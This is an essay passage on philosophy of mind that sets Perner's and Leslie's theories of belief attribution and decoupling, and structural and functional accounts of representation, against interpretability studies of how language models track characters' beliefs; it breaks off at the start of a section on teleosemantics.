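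Tracking registrations takes less processing than tracking beliefs, but it also limits what the system can track. Registration relates a person to an object and its properties, so it cannot capture the belief that there is no red ball in the cupboard. It also leaves out how the person thinks of the object. If Lois last encountered Clark on the roof as Superman, she registers Clark there, even if she doesn't know that they are the same man. A system that tracked only registrations would therefore predict that she will look for Clark on the roof.

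There is some evidence that adults track other people's perspectives automatically. In one experiment, people judged how many objects they could see while a computer-generated figure in the scene saw either the same number or fewer. They were slower when the figure saw fewer, even in a block of 52 trials that never asked about its perspective. A rule that only links one behaviour to another could not easily explain this, because it would produce no information about what the figure sees that could interfere with people's own judgments.

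The lookback mechanism in Llama-3-70B looks much like a way of tracking registrations, since it links characters to objects and takes account of who could see whom. Each container in the stories has only one description, so the experiments cannot show whether the model could do more than track registrations. Researchers could test this with an interchange intervention on stories like Lois's, taking the state from a story in which she knows who Clark is and inserting it into one in which she does not. If the state holds how she thinks of him, the model's prediction about Lois should change from the desk to the roof, while its answer about where Clark really is should stay the same.

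### Attributing knowledge without attributing beliefs

Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argue in *Knowledge before Belief* (2021) that representing what others know is more basic than representing what they believe. Apes and monkeys keep track of what others have seen but do poorly on false-belief tasks, and adults judge what someone knows faster than what that person believes.

Attributing knowledge may need no metarepresentation in Perner's sense. If Ben knows that the cup is red, the system can use its own record that the cup is red and add that Ben has access to it. If Anna does not know, the system does not credit her with that access. A system could understand a great deal about people in this way, and it would be odd to deny that it had a theory of mind. Defenders of Perner's view can accept this, because their requirement concerns attributing belief. A system that knows only that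 Anna is unaware of the new colour cannot yet predict that she will look for a blue cup.

Apperly and Butterfill's theory also gives Perner some support, because they say explicitly that an efficient system of the kind they describe cannot be reasoning about beliefs as such. They differ from him mainly in thinking that something more interesting than rules about behaviour comes before such reasoning.

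A harder objection is that adults may seldom meet this demand. Someone who says that James ran for the bus because it was about to leave cites a fact about the bus, not anything in James's mind. Perner suggested that adults often reason this way. His demand is therefore best understood as requiring that a system be able to represent beliefs when it matters, for example when Lois needs to find Clark, but not every time it thinks about somebody.

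The system also does not have to state what a belief is. Rules in its weights could give it what Dennett calls tacit knowledge that beliefs can be wrong and that evidence corrects them, as long as the states those rules work on represent what Anna believes about the cup. Such a system would expect Anna to be surprised when she sees the red cup, but would not expect Ben to be surprised when he ends his game.

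## The attributed belief must be kept apart from the system's own picture of the world

A system that expects Anna to be surprised by the red cup needs both "blue", to work out what she expects to see, and "red", to work out that she is wrong. If it added "the cup is blue" to its record of the facts, it would either contradict itself or lose track of the real colour. The opposite mistake is to attribute one's own knowledge to the other person, as children do when they fail the Sally-Anne test by pointing to the marble's real location.

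Psychologists call the separation that prevents both errors "decoupling". Alan Leslie, one of the three psychologists who ran the Sally-Anne experiment, developed the idea to explain how toddlers can pretend.

### Bananas and telephones

Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, started from a puzzle about pretend play in very young children. A two-year-old who is still learning what telephones are will talk into a banana as if it were one. If she did this by linking her concept of a telephone to the banana, in the same way she links it to real telephones, the concept would come to cover some bananas, and each new game would blur it further. Soon she could not play the game, because nobody can pretend that a banana is a telephone if they think it is one. Leslie called this problem "representational abuse".

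Pretending also differs from making a mistake. Someone who jumps up because he thinks he sees a spider on the table acts as if a spider were there, but he is not pretending. A child who pretends must know the real situation while she plays, so she needs two representations of the banana with different functions.

Leslie identified three basic forms of pretence and noticed that they match three odd features of how people report mental states. One is referential opacity, as in the Lois and Clark example. The other two concern truth and existence, since "Anna believes that the cup is blue" can be true even if the cup is red or there is no cup.

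| What the child pretends | Example | What no longer holds as usual | The same feature in a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thing is another thing | A banana is a telephone | Reference | Lois believes that Superman is on the roof, but not that Clark is |
| Something has a property it lacks | A dry table is wet | Truth | Anna believes that the red cup is blue |
| Something exists that does not | Teddy is wearing a hat | Existence | Anna believes that there is a ghost in the kitchen |

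Leslie concluded that the same kind of inner representation lies behind both. Infants begin with what he called primary representations, which describe the world literally. Between about 18 and 24 months, children begin to use copies of these that lack the usual connections to the world. Leslie wrote the copies in quotation marks because they work rather like reported speech. Someone who reports that Ben said "the cup is blue" is not claiming that the cup is blue.

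### What the quotation marks do

Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, described the effect of decoupling on reasoning by imagining a simple device that looks for contradictions. The device finds one in "the empty cup is full" but none in "I pretend the empty cup 'it is full'", because it checks the words inside the quotation marks separately from those outside. It does find one in "I pretend the cup 'it is both empty and full'", where both contradictory terms are inside the quotation marks.

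Conclusions drawn from a pretence also stay within the pretence. A child who knows that liquid runs out of an upturned cup can use this in a game, but if she spills pretend tea, she will conclude only that the table is wet in the game. Leslie tested this with ten children aged between 26 and 36 months. Each child "filled" two toy cups with juice or tea, and then the experimenter turned one upside down, shook it and put it back. All ten children correctly pointed to the "full" and "empty" cups, although both had been empty throughout.

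In the upturned cup example, the children pretended that the cup was empty, and it really was, so decoupling does not require the content to be false. A true belief must also be kept separate. If Anna watches Ben paint the cup red, her belief matches the facts, but the system still has to store it apart from its own record. Otherwise, when Ben repaints the cup green behind her back and the system updates its record, the belief it attributes to Anna would change too.

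The decoupled copy is only one part of what Leslie called a metarepresentation. The whole structure identifies an agent, an attitude, an anchor (the real thing that the attitude concerns) and a description, as in these two examples:

- BELIEVES (Anna, the cup, "it is blue")
- PRETENDS (Ben, the cup, "it is a hat")

The anchor matters because Anna is wrong about this particular cup, not about cups in general. The attitude relates the other three parts to each other. Leslie took BELIEVES and PRETENDS to be basic concepts that nobody can define in simpler terms. He thought children have them early because an innate, specialised mechanism supplies them, and that this mechanism is damaged in autism.

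### Perner's objection and Leslie's reply

Perner accepted decoupling but denied that it requires any concept of representation. He held that a child can pretend once she has one model for the kitchen and another for the game.

Jarrold, Carruthers and colleagues side with Perner in *Pretend Play*, arguing that copying a representation is not the same as representing it. A portrait of a woman painted from a photograph is a picture of the woman, not of the photograph. Similarly, a child who copies "this is a banana" and turns the copy into "this is a telephone" is still thinking about the banana. Jarrold and colleagues agree that Leslie's full four-part structure would be a metarepresentation, but they see no reason why a child playing alone would need one. She can suppose that the banana is a telephone without believing it.

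They also point out that Perner overlooked desire. Even quite simple animals want things, and wanting something involves representing a state of affairs that does not exist yet. The ability to represent such a state without mistaking it for fact may therefore be very common.

Leslie replied that separate models leave out how a person is related to the model. Perner had written that the child merely "associates" the person with it, but a child can associate can-openers with kitchens without thinking that can-openers have beliefs about kitchens. Perner also suggested that young children see a pretender as someone who acts as if something were true. Leslie asked how the child could then explain the behaviour, since there is no telephone to cause it. Someone with a false belief also acts as if something were true, so Leslie saw no good reason to explain two-year-olds' understanding of pretence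 in terms of behaviour but four-year-olds' understanding of Sally's false belief in terms of her mind.

Leslie also thought that Perner expected too much of children who pass the Sally-Anne test. In cognitive science, a mental image of a cat on a mat and a mental sentence with the same content count as different representations, because they differ in form. Leslie pointed out that passing the test shows only that children distinguish beliefs by their content and whether it is true. This is correct, but Perner can defend his view without requiring children to distinguish beliefs by form. He needs only the claim that the child takes Anna's belief to be about the real cup and to be wrong about it.

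The best evidence for Leslie's position comes from tests with photographs. Deborah Zaitchik replaced Sally with a Polaroid camera, which takes a picture of an object before somebody moves it. Three-year-olds have trouble with the outdated photograph as well as the outdated belief. Autistic children usually pass the photograph test but fail the belief test. They therefore seem able to keep an old location apart from the current one, but to have trouble with belief in particular.

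The debate remains unsettled. According to Stich and Tarzia, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich developed a rival theory on which young children understand pretence in terms of behaviour, without attributing mental states. Friedman and Leslie (2007) answered that no purely behavioural description captures pretence. Lillard (2001), in *Pretend Play as Twin Earth*, reviewed the evidence for a metarepresentational theory and concluded that it did not support the theory. However, the theory she describes holds that children knowingly consider mental representations as they play, whereas Leslie attributed the ability to a mechanism that requires no theorising by the child.

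Leslie and Perner can agree that a neural network must keep the content it attributes separate from its own picture of the world. Leslie would also look for something that marks the content as believed rather than pretended, while Perner would require more than a label.

### Two colours for one cup

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han looked for this separation in language models. They used very short stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The text then continues with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is", and the model has to supply a colour. They randomised the order of the two sentences so that repeating the most recent colour would not work.

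Most of the models were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They tended to repeat the last colour until the researchers put four worked examples in front of the story. The examples used different verbs and sentence patterns, so the models could not just copy them. When asked about Anna, the models then gave her colour between 82% and 100% of the time and the real colour at most 3% of the time.

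A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters (weights), did not manage this. Four examples helped it infer what a character believed from what she had seen, and it then did so 87% of the time, whatever the order of events. But the examples made its answers about beliefs worse on stories that state both a belief and a conflicting fact. Inferring someone's belief and keeping it apart from the facts thus seem to be different abilities, at least in this model. The paper's interventions used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

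The researchers also compared two ways a story can convey a belief. An *asserted* belief is stated outright. A *derived* belief has to be worked out, as in "Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol thinks the cup is". When they changed which painter Carol saw, the answer changed in about 99% of the 200 stories for each of three models. When they added a sentence about who saw whom to a story with an asserted belief, the answer stayed the same in all cases for two Qwen models and in 95% for Mistral-7B.

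To test whether asserted and derived beliefs end up in the same place, the researchers used distributed alignment search. This leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains only the choice of a subspace, looking for the one that best changes the answer when its contents are replaced with those from another story. They trained a subspace on each kind of belief and tested it on the other. In the base models, each subspace had 74% to 97% as much effect on the other kind of belief as on its own. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B was less balanced, at 47% in one direction and 89% in the other. So beliefs that the model retrieves by a lookback and beliefs that it reads directly seem to arrive in largely the same subspace.

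### The value slot

The researchers then tested whether this subspace is used only for beliefs. They trained a subspace to control the answer to "Anna thinks the cup is" and applied it to "In fact the cup is". It had 95% of its usual effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B, while random subspaces had almost no effect. The result held at five depths of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It was similar, at 94%, when the 14-billion-parameter model named materials instead of colours.

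The value slot holds "blue" when Anna believes the colour is blue and "red" when the colour really is red, and it works the same way in both cases. In Leslie's terms, it lacks the quotation marks that would separate Anna's belief from the system's own picture of the world. The slot alone is poor evidence of belief attribution, since it might hold only the next word to print.

The activations at the colour words do contain information about whose colour it is. A linear probe trained on these activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could tell perfectly, in layers 1 to 28, whether a word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the sentence about reality. This is unsurprising, since attention can easily carry information from "believes" to "blue" a few words later. But the effect of replacing the value slot's contents does not depend on this information. Researchers who relied on the probe would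 probably have concluded that the belief was stored with a label attached, and that the model used the label at that word to distinguish the belief from reality.

### The router

The researchers found the separation at the position where the question ends. Their test uses an extra story, which they call an anchor, about a different object in a different colour. Suppose the main story is still the one in which Anna believes the red cup is blue, and it ends with "The cup is", which the models usually complete with "red". The anchor might say that Ben believes a bowl is green. They copy a small part of the activations from the anchor into the end of the question about the cup.

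The model should answer "green" if the copied part carries a colour, and "blue", which the anchor never mentions, if it carries only the instruction to read out the believed colour. Each model answered "blue" in all 90 test stories. With an anchor about reality, the models instead answered a question about Anna's belief with the cup's real colour, again in every case. The researchers call the copied part of the activations the router.

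There are two routers, one for belief and one for reality. When the researchers used either router in place of the other, it had at most 28% of the correct router's effect, below the 30% limit they had set before testing Mistral and OLMo. The two subspaces also point in nearly unrelated directions. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, a router trained on the word "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it does more than detect one verb.

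A successful swap does not prove that the network uses the router in normal operation. This is a version of the worry raised by Sutter and colleagues about flexible alignment maps. The researchers therefore removed the router without putting anything in its place:

h_new = h − P(h),

where h is the vector at the end of the question and P(h) is its part in the router's subspace. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on the question about Anna's belief fell from 95.6% to 0%, and the model tended towards the cup's real colour. Removing the router for reality lowered accuracy on the real colour from 100% to 2.2%. Qwen2.5-7B, which was much less accurate to begin with, fell from 60% to 0% on belief and from 77% to 2% on reality. Removing a random subspace of the same size, or the other router, had hardly any effect. The researchers ran this test on only two models, but it is the strongest evidence in the paper,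 because it disturbs nothing except the part in question and produces the very error that decoupling should prevent.

One control did not work as intended. Copying from an anchor about belief into a question that is already about belief should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it partly disrupted the answers. In Mistral, the copy preserved the answer 67% of the time, compared with 63% for a random subspace, so the test is uninformative. The researchers suspect that the copied activations were slightly unlike anything these models produce on their own. That is plausible, but a perfect score on the main test does not mean that the anchor method has no side effects.

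The stories also test something slightly different from what a philosopher might want. "Red" is the real colour only within the story, and the model's only information about the cup comes from the text. Full decoupling would also have to protect what the model learned in training. If Anna believes in a story that Paris is in Italy, the model should answer questions about her accordingly but still place Paris in France in its own answers.

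### Paintings, yesterdays and hypotheses

Readers must keep other contents besides beliefs apart from the facts. A cup that is blue may be green in a painting and may have been white yesterday. Philosophers and linguists usually treat such cases separately because their logic differs. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed instead that they all result from one operation, in which language opens a "mental space" where things can have different properties.

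Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested this proposal on three models with about 3 billion parameters each. They used nine kinds of context: beliefs, paintings, dreams, films, reported speech, the past, yesterday, hypotheses and possibilities. They trained a subspace to control which colour the model gives in one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be white", and applied it unchanged to the others. To measure how well this worked they calculated

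transfer = (cross − random) / (own − random),

where "cross" is the share of answers the subspace changes in another kind of context, "own" is the share it changes in the kind it was trained on, and "random" is the share that a random subspace of the same size changes. If a random subspace changed 30% of answers, and the trained one changed 100% in its own context and 80% in another, the transfer would be 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

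Transfer averaged 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism, and Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B only just reached it, with some runs falling below. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others. But a subspace trained on the past also controlled the future, which was not used in training, in 81% to 90% of cases.

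Steele and colleagues explain that this sharing is compatible with the finding that belief and reality have separate routers, because the sharing is among departures from reality, while the separation is between a departure and reality itself. It is still an open question whether two departures, such as a belief and a painting of the same cup, have separate routers.

Steele and colleagues also found no sign that belief has a special status within the shared subspace. The nine kinds of context form loose groups. A probe trained to recognise one kind did well on others in the same group, such as belief and reported speech (0.89 to 0.92), and less well on other groups (0.53 to 0.76). Belief was no further from hypotheses than the groups generally were from each other. This is surprising if aspectuality sets beliefs apart from hypotheses. However, no story in the study gives one thing two names,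 so the result concerns how models mark the context, not whether they handle aspectuality.

In another experiment, the story gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Replacing one subspace in Qwen2.5-3B always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who received the object. Replacing a second subspace always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. Qwen could thus report one colour and reason from another. Falcon3 showed a weaker version of the pattern. This matters for decoupling because Leslie's quotation marks have to contain whole chains of inference, and the experiments on belief checked only which colour the model would name.

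Models also failed to keep some contents apart. When asked about "X might believe the cup is blue", where X in fact believes it is red, even capable models often answered "red". They usually kept other complicated contexts distinct, such as what somebody used to believe or once said.

### What Leslie and Perner could say about the router

The experiments suggest that language models with 7 billion parameters or more can hold an attributed colour and a conflicting fact at once, and that they use a distinct part of their activations to select which one to give. This is the kind of separation that decoupling requires. Leslie, however, thought the mind marks the copy off from the facts when it makes the copy, whereas these models hold both colours in the same kind of slot and keep them apart by how they retrieve them in response to the question.

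The evidence is thin. Both papers are preprints from the same three researchers. The stories come from a few templates with four colours and short names, and the models in the interventions had at most about 24 billion parameters, with most between 3 and 14 billion. The three models behind the main evidence for a shared router also did badly, at least without examples, on the belief paper's test of working out what Carol believes from whom she saw. A model that is good at attributing beliefs might not have a shared router. The researchers found the same pattern for paintings in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but did not report the full comparison across contexts.

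Leslie could welcome the shared format, since he held that believing and pretending belong to a single representational system. He would expect them to differ in which attitude fills the slot in his four-part structure. The data are compatible with that, because the subspace that carried over between contexts can contain different numbers for a belief and a painting, and the loose grouping suggests that to some extent it does. The paintings fit his view less well, because a painting has no mind and he thought that a specialised mechanism deals with minds. His main evidence for that mechanism was the autistic children who passed the photograph test but failed the belief test.

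He might therefore compare the router with another part of his theory, a general "selection processor". People's beliefs are mostly true, so a child first guesses that Sally's belief is true, and then has to suppress this guess and pick out what Sally saw. Leslie thought that three-year-olds fail because this general ability is still weak, not because they lack the concept of belief. In one experiment, the question "Where will Sally look for her marble *first*?" helped 83% of them to pass. When Sally had watched the move, 88% still answered correctly, so they were not merely pointing at the first location. The models have a similar default, since they complete "The cup is" with the real colour at least 75% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the selection processor helps to work out what Sally believes, whereas the router chooses between colours that the network already has.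 If Leslie made this comparison, he would have to say that the part of the model specific to belief has not yet been found.

Other psychologists would see less of a problem. Sperber summarises a proposal by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that humans evolved general systems for decoupling, which serve planning, communication, pretence and deception as well as understanding other minds. If training on text produced something similar, we would expect a router that treats beliefs and paintings alike.

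Perner would take the results to show that the networks, like a child of about two, can keep several models of a situation and find the right one by its label. "In the painting" and "Anna believes" are such labels, so it makes sense that the same machinery reads both. He would still want to know whether the network predicts surprise only where there is a belief. The router offers a way to test this, in a story where Anna comes back into the kitchen and looks at the cup. The network should predict that she will be surprised and change her mind if the router's contents came from a question about what she *believes*, and predict neither if they came from a question about what she *painted*.

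## Content from structure: states that mirror what they stand for

If we call one subspace a value slot that holds "blue" and another a router for belief, we assume that these activations stand for something. Activations are only numbers, so something must make a pattern of them represent the colour Anna believes the cup to be. One proposal is that a state can get its content the way a map does, because its parts are related to one another as the parts of its target are. Philosophers call this structural representation.

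A map of a valley might show a church, a mill and a bridge as three dots. The dots look nothing like buildings, but if the church is west of the mill, its dot is to the left of the mill's dot. A walker can therefore learn from the map how the buildings are arranged before going there. For Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, structural representation matters because the shared structure lets people reason about the representation and draw conclusions about what it depicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* adopts his term for this, "surrogative reasoning", and notes that words in a dictionary do not allow it, so a reader cannot learn about a mill by examining the word "mill".

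The relations inside a representation can differ in kind from those in its target. In a rat's hippocampus, each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for adjacent places strongly excite one another. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the strength of the connections thus mirrors how near the places are. In some models of route planning, the brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal before the animal sets off.

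Artiga (2026) cites ten defences of the idea and quotes the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who sees an "emerging consensus" in its favour.

### The formal definition

The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie gave the usual definition in 2004, which Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, quotes and adopts. Let V be the set of parts of the vehicle and O a set of objects, each with some relations among its members. The vehicle structurally resembles the objects if, for at least some of the parts and relations, there is a one-to-one mapping f from parts to objects and a one-to-one mapping g from relations to relations such that

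whenever r(v₁, v₂) holds in the vehicle, g(r)(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds among the objects.

On the map, f takes each dot to a building, and g takes "is to the left of" to "is west of". Relations can also have more than two places. If every part and relation had a partner and the match held in both directions, the two systems would be isomorphic, which means they would have exactly the same structure. Gładziejewski does not require this, because a useful map can leave out footpaths.

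### Two people, two objects, two colours

Suppose a cup and a bowl are both red. Anna left before Ben painted the cup, so she believes the cup is blue and the bowl is red. Ben believes both are red.

A vehicle for these beliefs could have six parts: a₁ and a₂ for Anna and Ben, o₁ and o₂ for the cup and the bowl, and c₁ and c₂ for blue and red. It also needs a relation L that links a person, an object and a colour. In a network, L might hold when attention retrieves that colour for a question about that person and object. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible links, and to mirror who believes what, exactly four must hold:

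- L(a₁, o₁, c₁): Anna believes that the cup is blue.
- L(a₁, o₂, c₂): Anna believes that the bowl is red.
- L(a₂, o₁, c₂): Ben believes that the cup is red.
- L(a₂, o₂, c₂): Ben believes that the bowl is red.

The word "exactly" makes the condition stronger than O'Brien and Opie's definition, which a system with no links at all would satisfy trivially. To mirror who is wrong, the system needs a second relation, F, for the objects' real colours, with F(o₁, c₂) and F(o₂, c₂). Anna is wrong about an object if L links her and the object to a colour that F does not assign to it.

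These four links are still not enough to make a state about belief. If Ben looked at both objects after painting the cup, the links also match the colour in which each person last saw each object. If Anna and Ben had each painted a picture of the cup and the bowl in those colours, the links would match the pictures too. To mirror beliefs in particular, a state has to preserve relations that beliefs have and that pictures and past sightings lack.

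The most important of these connects belief and desire to action. Other things being equal,

if a believes that o has colour c, and a wants something of colour c, then a reaches for o.

A system mirrors this pattern if its link for the belief combines with a state for the desire to produce a state for the action. In the example, it should then predict the following:

| Person | Believes | If they want something blue | If they want something red |
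|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | The cup is blue and the bowl is red | Reaches for the cup | Reaches for the bowl |
| Ben | Both are red | Reaches for neither | Reaches for either |

If the link between Anna, the cup and blue meant only that she had painted a picture of a blue cup, wanting something blue would give her no reason to reach for the real cup.

Distinguishing belief from what Anna last saw requires relations that describe how beliefs change. Suppose that Ben phones her and says that he has painted the cup red. She last saw it blue, but she now believes that it is red, and if she wants something blue she will leave it alone. The system should therefore also preserve these patterns:

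- Seeing an object's colour, or hearing about it from someone trustworthy, normally replaces an earlier belief about it.
- Seeing a colour that conflicts with one's belief causes surprise, and then a new belief.

It is unclear how many such patterns a state must preserve, and any exact threshold would be arbitrary. It seems reasonable to say that the more of them a state preserves, the better it mirrors belief, as one map can be more accurate than another.

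### Why resemblance is cheap

Bertrand Russell claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world. In reply, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough things in it has any structure you like.

Six people waiting for a bus can be paired with the representational vehicle's six parts in 6! = 720 ways. For any such pairing, we can define a relation, "snarking", that holds among three of the people if and only if L holds among the corresponding parts. The vehicle then mirrors the snarking relation as perfectly as it mirrors who believes what. If such relations count, almost any state represents almost everything.

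Excluding invented relations like snarking would not solve the problem, because genuine relations can match by accident. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to correspond to distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids.

Another objection is that resemblance is symmetric and representation is not. If a portrait resembles a woman, she also resembles the portrait, but she does not represent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental representation credits this point to Nelson Goodman and lists it among the arguments that turned philosophers against explaining all thought by resemblance. O'Brien and Opie's definition is not strictly symmetric, since a footpath in the valley may have no counterpart on the map. That hardly helps, because the valley would not represent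 the map even if the map showed every footpath.

### The reply that only exploited relations count

The usual reply is that a correspondence matters only if the system relies on it to do something. Gładziejewski illustrates this with Robert Cummins's example, later discussed by Ramsey, of a self-driving car that has to get through an S-shaped track without sensing the walls. Inside the car is a groove of the same shape, and as the car moves, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the steering wheel. The car gets through because the groove matches the track, and bending either one would make it crash.

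This settles the direction of representation, since the car uses the groove to steer along the track and nothing does the reverse. It also rules out most accidental matches, because the rudder responds to the groove's shape, not its colour, and the car's success depends on the track's shape, not on anyone at the bus stop.

Using a resemblance is not quite sufficient, however. A key opens a door only if its shape fits the lock, but nobody would say that it represents the lock. Gładziejewski therefore proposes four conditions, which he considers jointly sufficient:

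- *Structural resemblance*: the state's structure matches that of its target, and the state needs this match to do its job.
- *Action guidance*: another part of the system uses the state to act successfully towards the target.
- *Decouplability*: the state can guide action without direct causal contact with the target.
- *Error detection*: the system can discover that the state is wrong, for example because the action fails.

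The groove is only weakly decoupled from the track, because it doesn't touch the track but is useful only while the car is driving on it. The decoupling would be strong if the car first tried out different grooves in a miniature model of itself. A system that attributed beliefs in this way would work out what Anna would do if Ben phoned her, even if he never does.

The account also allows for misrepresentation. If the car's groove fits a different track, the car still uses it on this one and crashes.

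The reply answers the symmetry objection but only partly answers Newman's, because it does not settle which of two genuine relations is the right one when both would explain the same successes. If a system only ever answers questions about people who believe what they last saw, it will do equally well by tracking sightings or tracking beliefs. A wider range of stories would distinguish the two.

Relying on success also raises a problem, since something must determine what counts as success, and structure cannot do that. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea asks whether isomorphism explains anything substantial in the theory of Ruth Millikan, who treats it as the basic relation between a representation and the world and uses function mainly to explain error. Structure still explains something that function, the subject of the next section, does not, namely why a system can deal with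 new cases. The walker can plan a route that nobody has taken, and a system that combines beliefs with desires can predict what Anna will do about a desire she has never had before. A list of ready-made answers could have the same function but would not help with cases it omits.

### Othello-GPT and what came after

The best-known example of an exploited structure in a transformer comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and others trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that probes could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. A powerful enough probe might have computed the board from the list of moves itself. But when the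 researchers altered the activations for a square, the network's next move changed to suit the altered board, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

Othello-GPT therefore seems to do what the reply to Newman requires, because the network's processing depends on the inner board and its success depends on how well that board matches the real one. Millière and Buckner treat it as a model case of an exploited correspondence, but they also describe later work suggesting that the network learned to track the board with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer, rather than a single compact method. They also find no evidence that it uses its board to try out future moves, which Gładziejewski's strong decoupling would involve.

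In 2024, Keyon Vafa and others tested such models for consistency in games, navigation tasks and logic puzzles. Their measures draw on the Myhill-Nerode theorem about formal languages. Applied to Othello, the idea is that if two sequences of moves lead to the same position, with the same player to move, the same continuations must be legal after both. Models that did well on existing tests differed in how coherent their inner models were.

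A similar test would be useful for belief. In one story, Anna sees a blue cup and leaves before Ben paints it red. In another, she never sees the cup, which is red, but Ben phones her and falsely says that it is blue. In both stories she believes the cup is blue, so a system whose states mirror her beliefs should make the same predictions about what she will reach for and whether the real colour will surprise her. Steele, Wen and Han's finding that stated and inferred beliefs are represented in largely the same subspace is a start, but it concerns only the colour the model gives.

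Othello is less useful for determining whether a model represents the world or only its text. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the game's rules work like a grammar, allowing some sequences of moves and excluding others. The moves also determine the board completely, so a system that knew everything about the sequences would know everything about the board. Ordinary text is not guaranteed to match the world in this way.

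### Williams on words and the world

Several studies have found that the activations of models trained on text mirror parts of the world. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and others compared activations for colour words in three models, including BERT, with a standard scheme that arranges colours by how similar they look. The match was modest but statistically significant, so words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found directions in Llama 2's activations that correspond to the locations of places and the dates of events.

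Williams argues that such findings do not yet show that a model represents colours or places. The match might be a coincidence or, more plausibly, a side effect. People use "navy" and "turquoise" in ways that reflect how the colours look, so a model that mirrored only the statistics of the words would also match the colours to some degree. To show that the model represents the colours themselves, researchers would have to show that it exploits its match with them.

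Williams divides this into two requirements. One, *causal sensitivity*, is that later processing responds to the relations between the inner states. Slight differences in hue between neurons would fail this requirement even if they happened to match something in the environment, because nothing in the brain responds to hue. For language models, his main evidence comes from work by Jack Merullo and others on capital cities. The network turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a vector to its activations, and adding the same vector to "China" could produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is at most part of how the model finds capitals.

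*Success relevance* means that the system does better at its task because its inner structure matches the target, so it depends on what the task is. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people had not yet heard, a model that answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams thinks that a model's training determines which of these is its task. Training only on the next word rewards probable text. Training on people's ratings of answers can also reward truth, which does more to favor inner structure that mirrors the world.

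A model that only predicts text could still represent the world as a means to that end, so Williams proposes an experiment to test whether it does. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match more closely either the world or the statistics of the text, and compare how much each change improves its performance. This requires cases where the structure of the world differs from the statistics of the text. For example, "Australia" probably occurs near "Sydney" more often than near "Canberra".

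The closest existing experiment, by Yida Chen and others in 2023, used DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Pushing the activations for a city away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, and pushing them towards those coordinates helped slightly. Williams objects that the researchers counted true answers as successes, although the models had only learned to predict text, and that they did not compare the effect with that of a purely linguistic structure. He concludes that text-trained models could represent the world in this way, but that it is still unclear whether any of them do.

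His argument seems right, and it applies even more directly to belief attribution. A system could track which colour words occur near Anna's name without tracking what she believes about colours.

### Do order-of-mention labels mirror beliefs?

Taken alone, the ordering IDs that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-3-70B mirror the text, since telling the same story in a different order would change the IDs without changing any character's beliefs.

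But the labels may work like the letters along the edge of a street map, which could be replaced by other letters without changing what the map shows. The important thing is which labels the model binds together. In their example, the model binds Bob, the bottle and the beer together whichever sentence comes first, so this binding behaves like the relation L.

It is harder to say what the binding mirrors. Sharing a sentence cannot be the whole explanation, because the model's answers also depend on who could observe whom, which is part of the structure of belief. But the answers of a system that tracked only registrations would depend on this too. Prakash and colleagues asked only what characters believe, so their results cannot show whether the binding has any of belief's connections with desire, action and surprise.

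A story could distinguish these relations. Anna sees that the cup is blue and leaves. Ben paints it red, then phones her and says it is now green, and she trusts him. The colour she last saw is blue, the real colour is red, and she believes it is green. Different versions would have to mention the colours in different orders, so that the model could not succeed by naming the last one. Researchers could then take the candidate state from a version in which Ben tells her the truth and insert it into the version in which he lies.

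If the state mirrors Anna's belief, changing it should change several predictions at once. The model should answer that she thinks the cup is red, and it should no longer predict that she will reach for it when she wants something green or that she will be surprised when she sees it. If only the colour word changes, the state mirrors which colour goes with Anna and the cup in the story, but not the role her belief plays.

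## Content from function: what a state was selected to do

Structural accounts rely on a system's success but cannot determine what counts as success. Suppose Anna is wrong about the colour of a red cup, and a network answers that she thinks it is red. The answer is a failure if the network's job is to report her belief, but a success if its job is to report the cup's colour. Teleosemantic theories use a system's history to determine its job. They hold that a state's content depends on its function, which is whatever effect led natural selection, learning or some similar process to favour that kind of state or the mechanism that produces it.

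### Why a state must be able to be wrong

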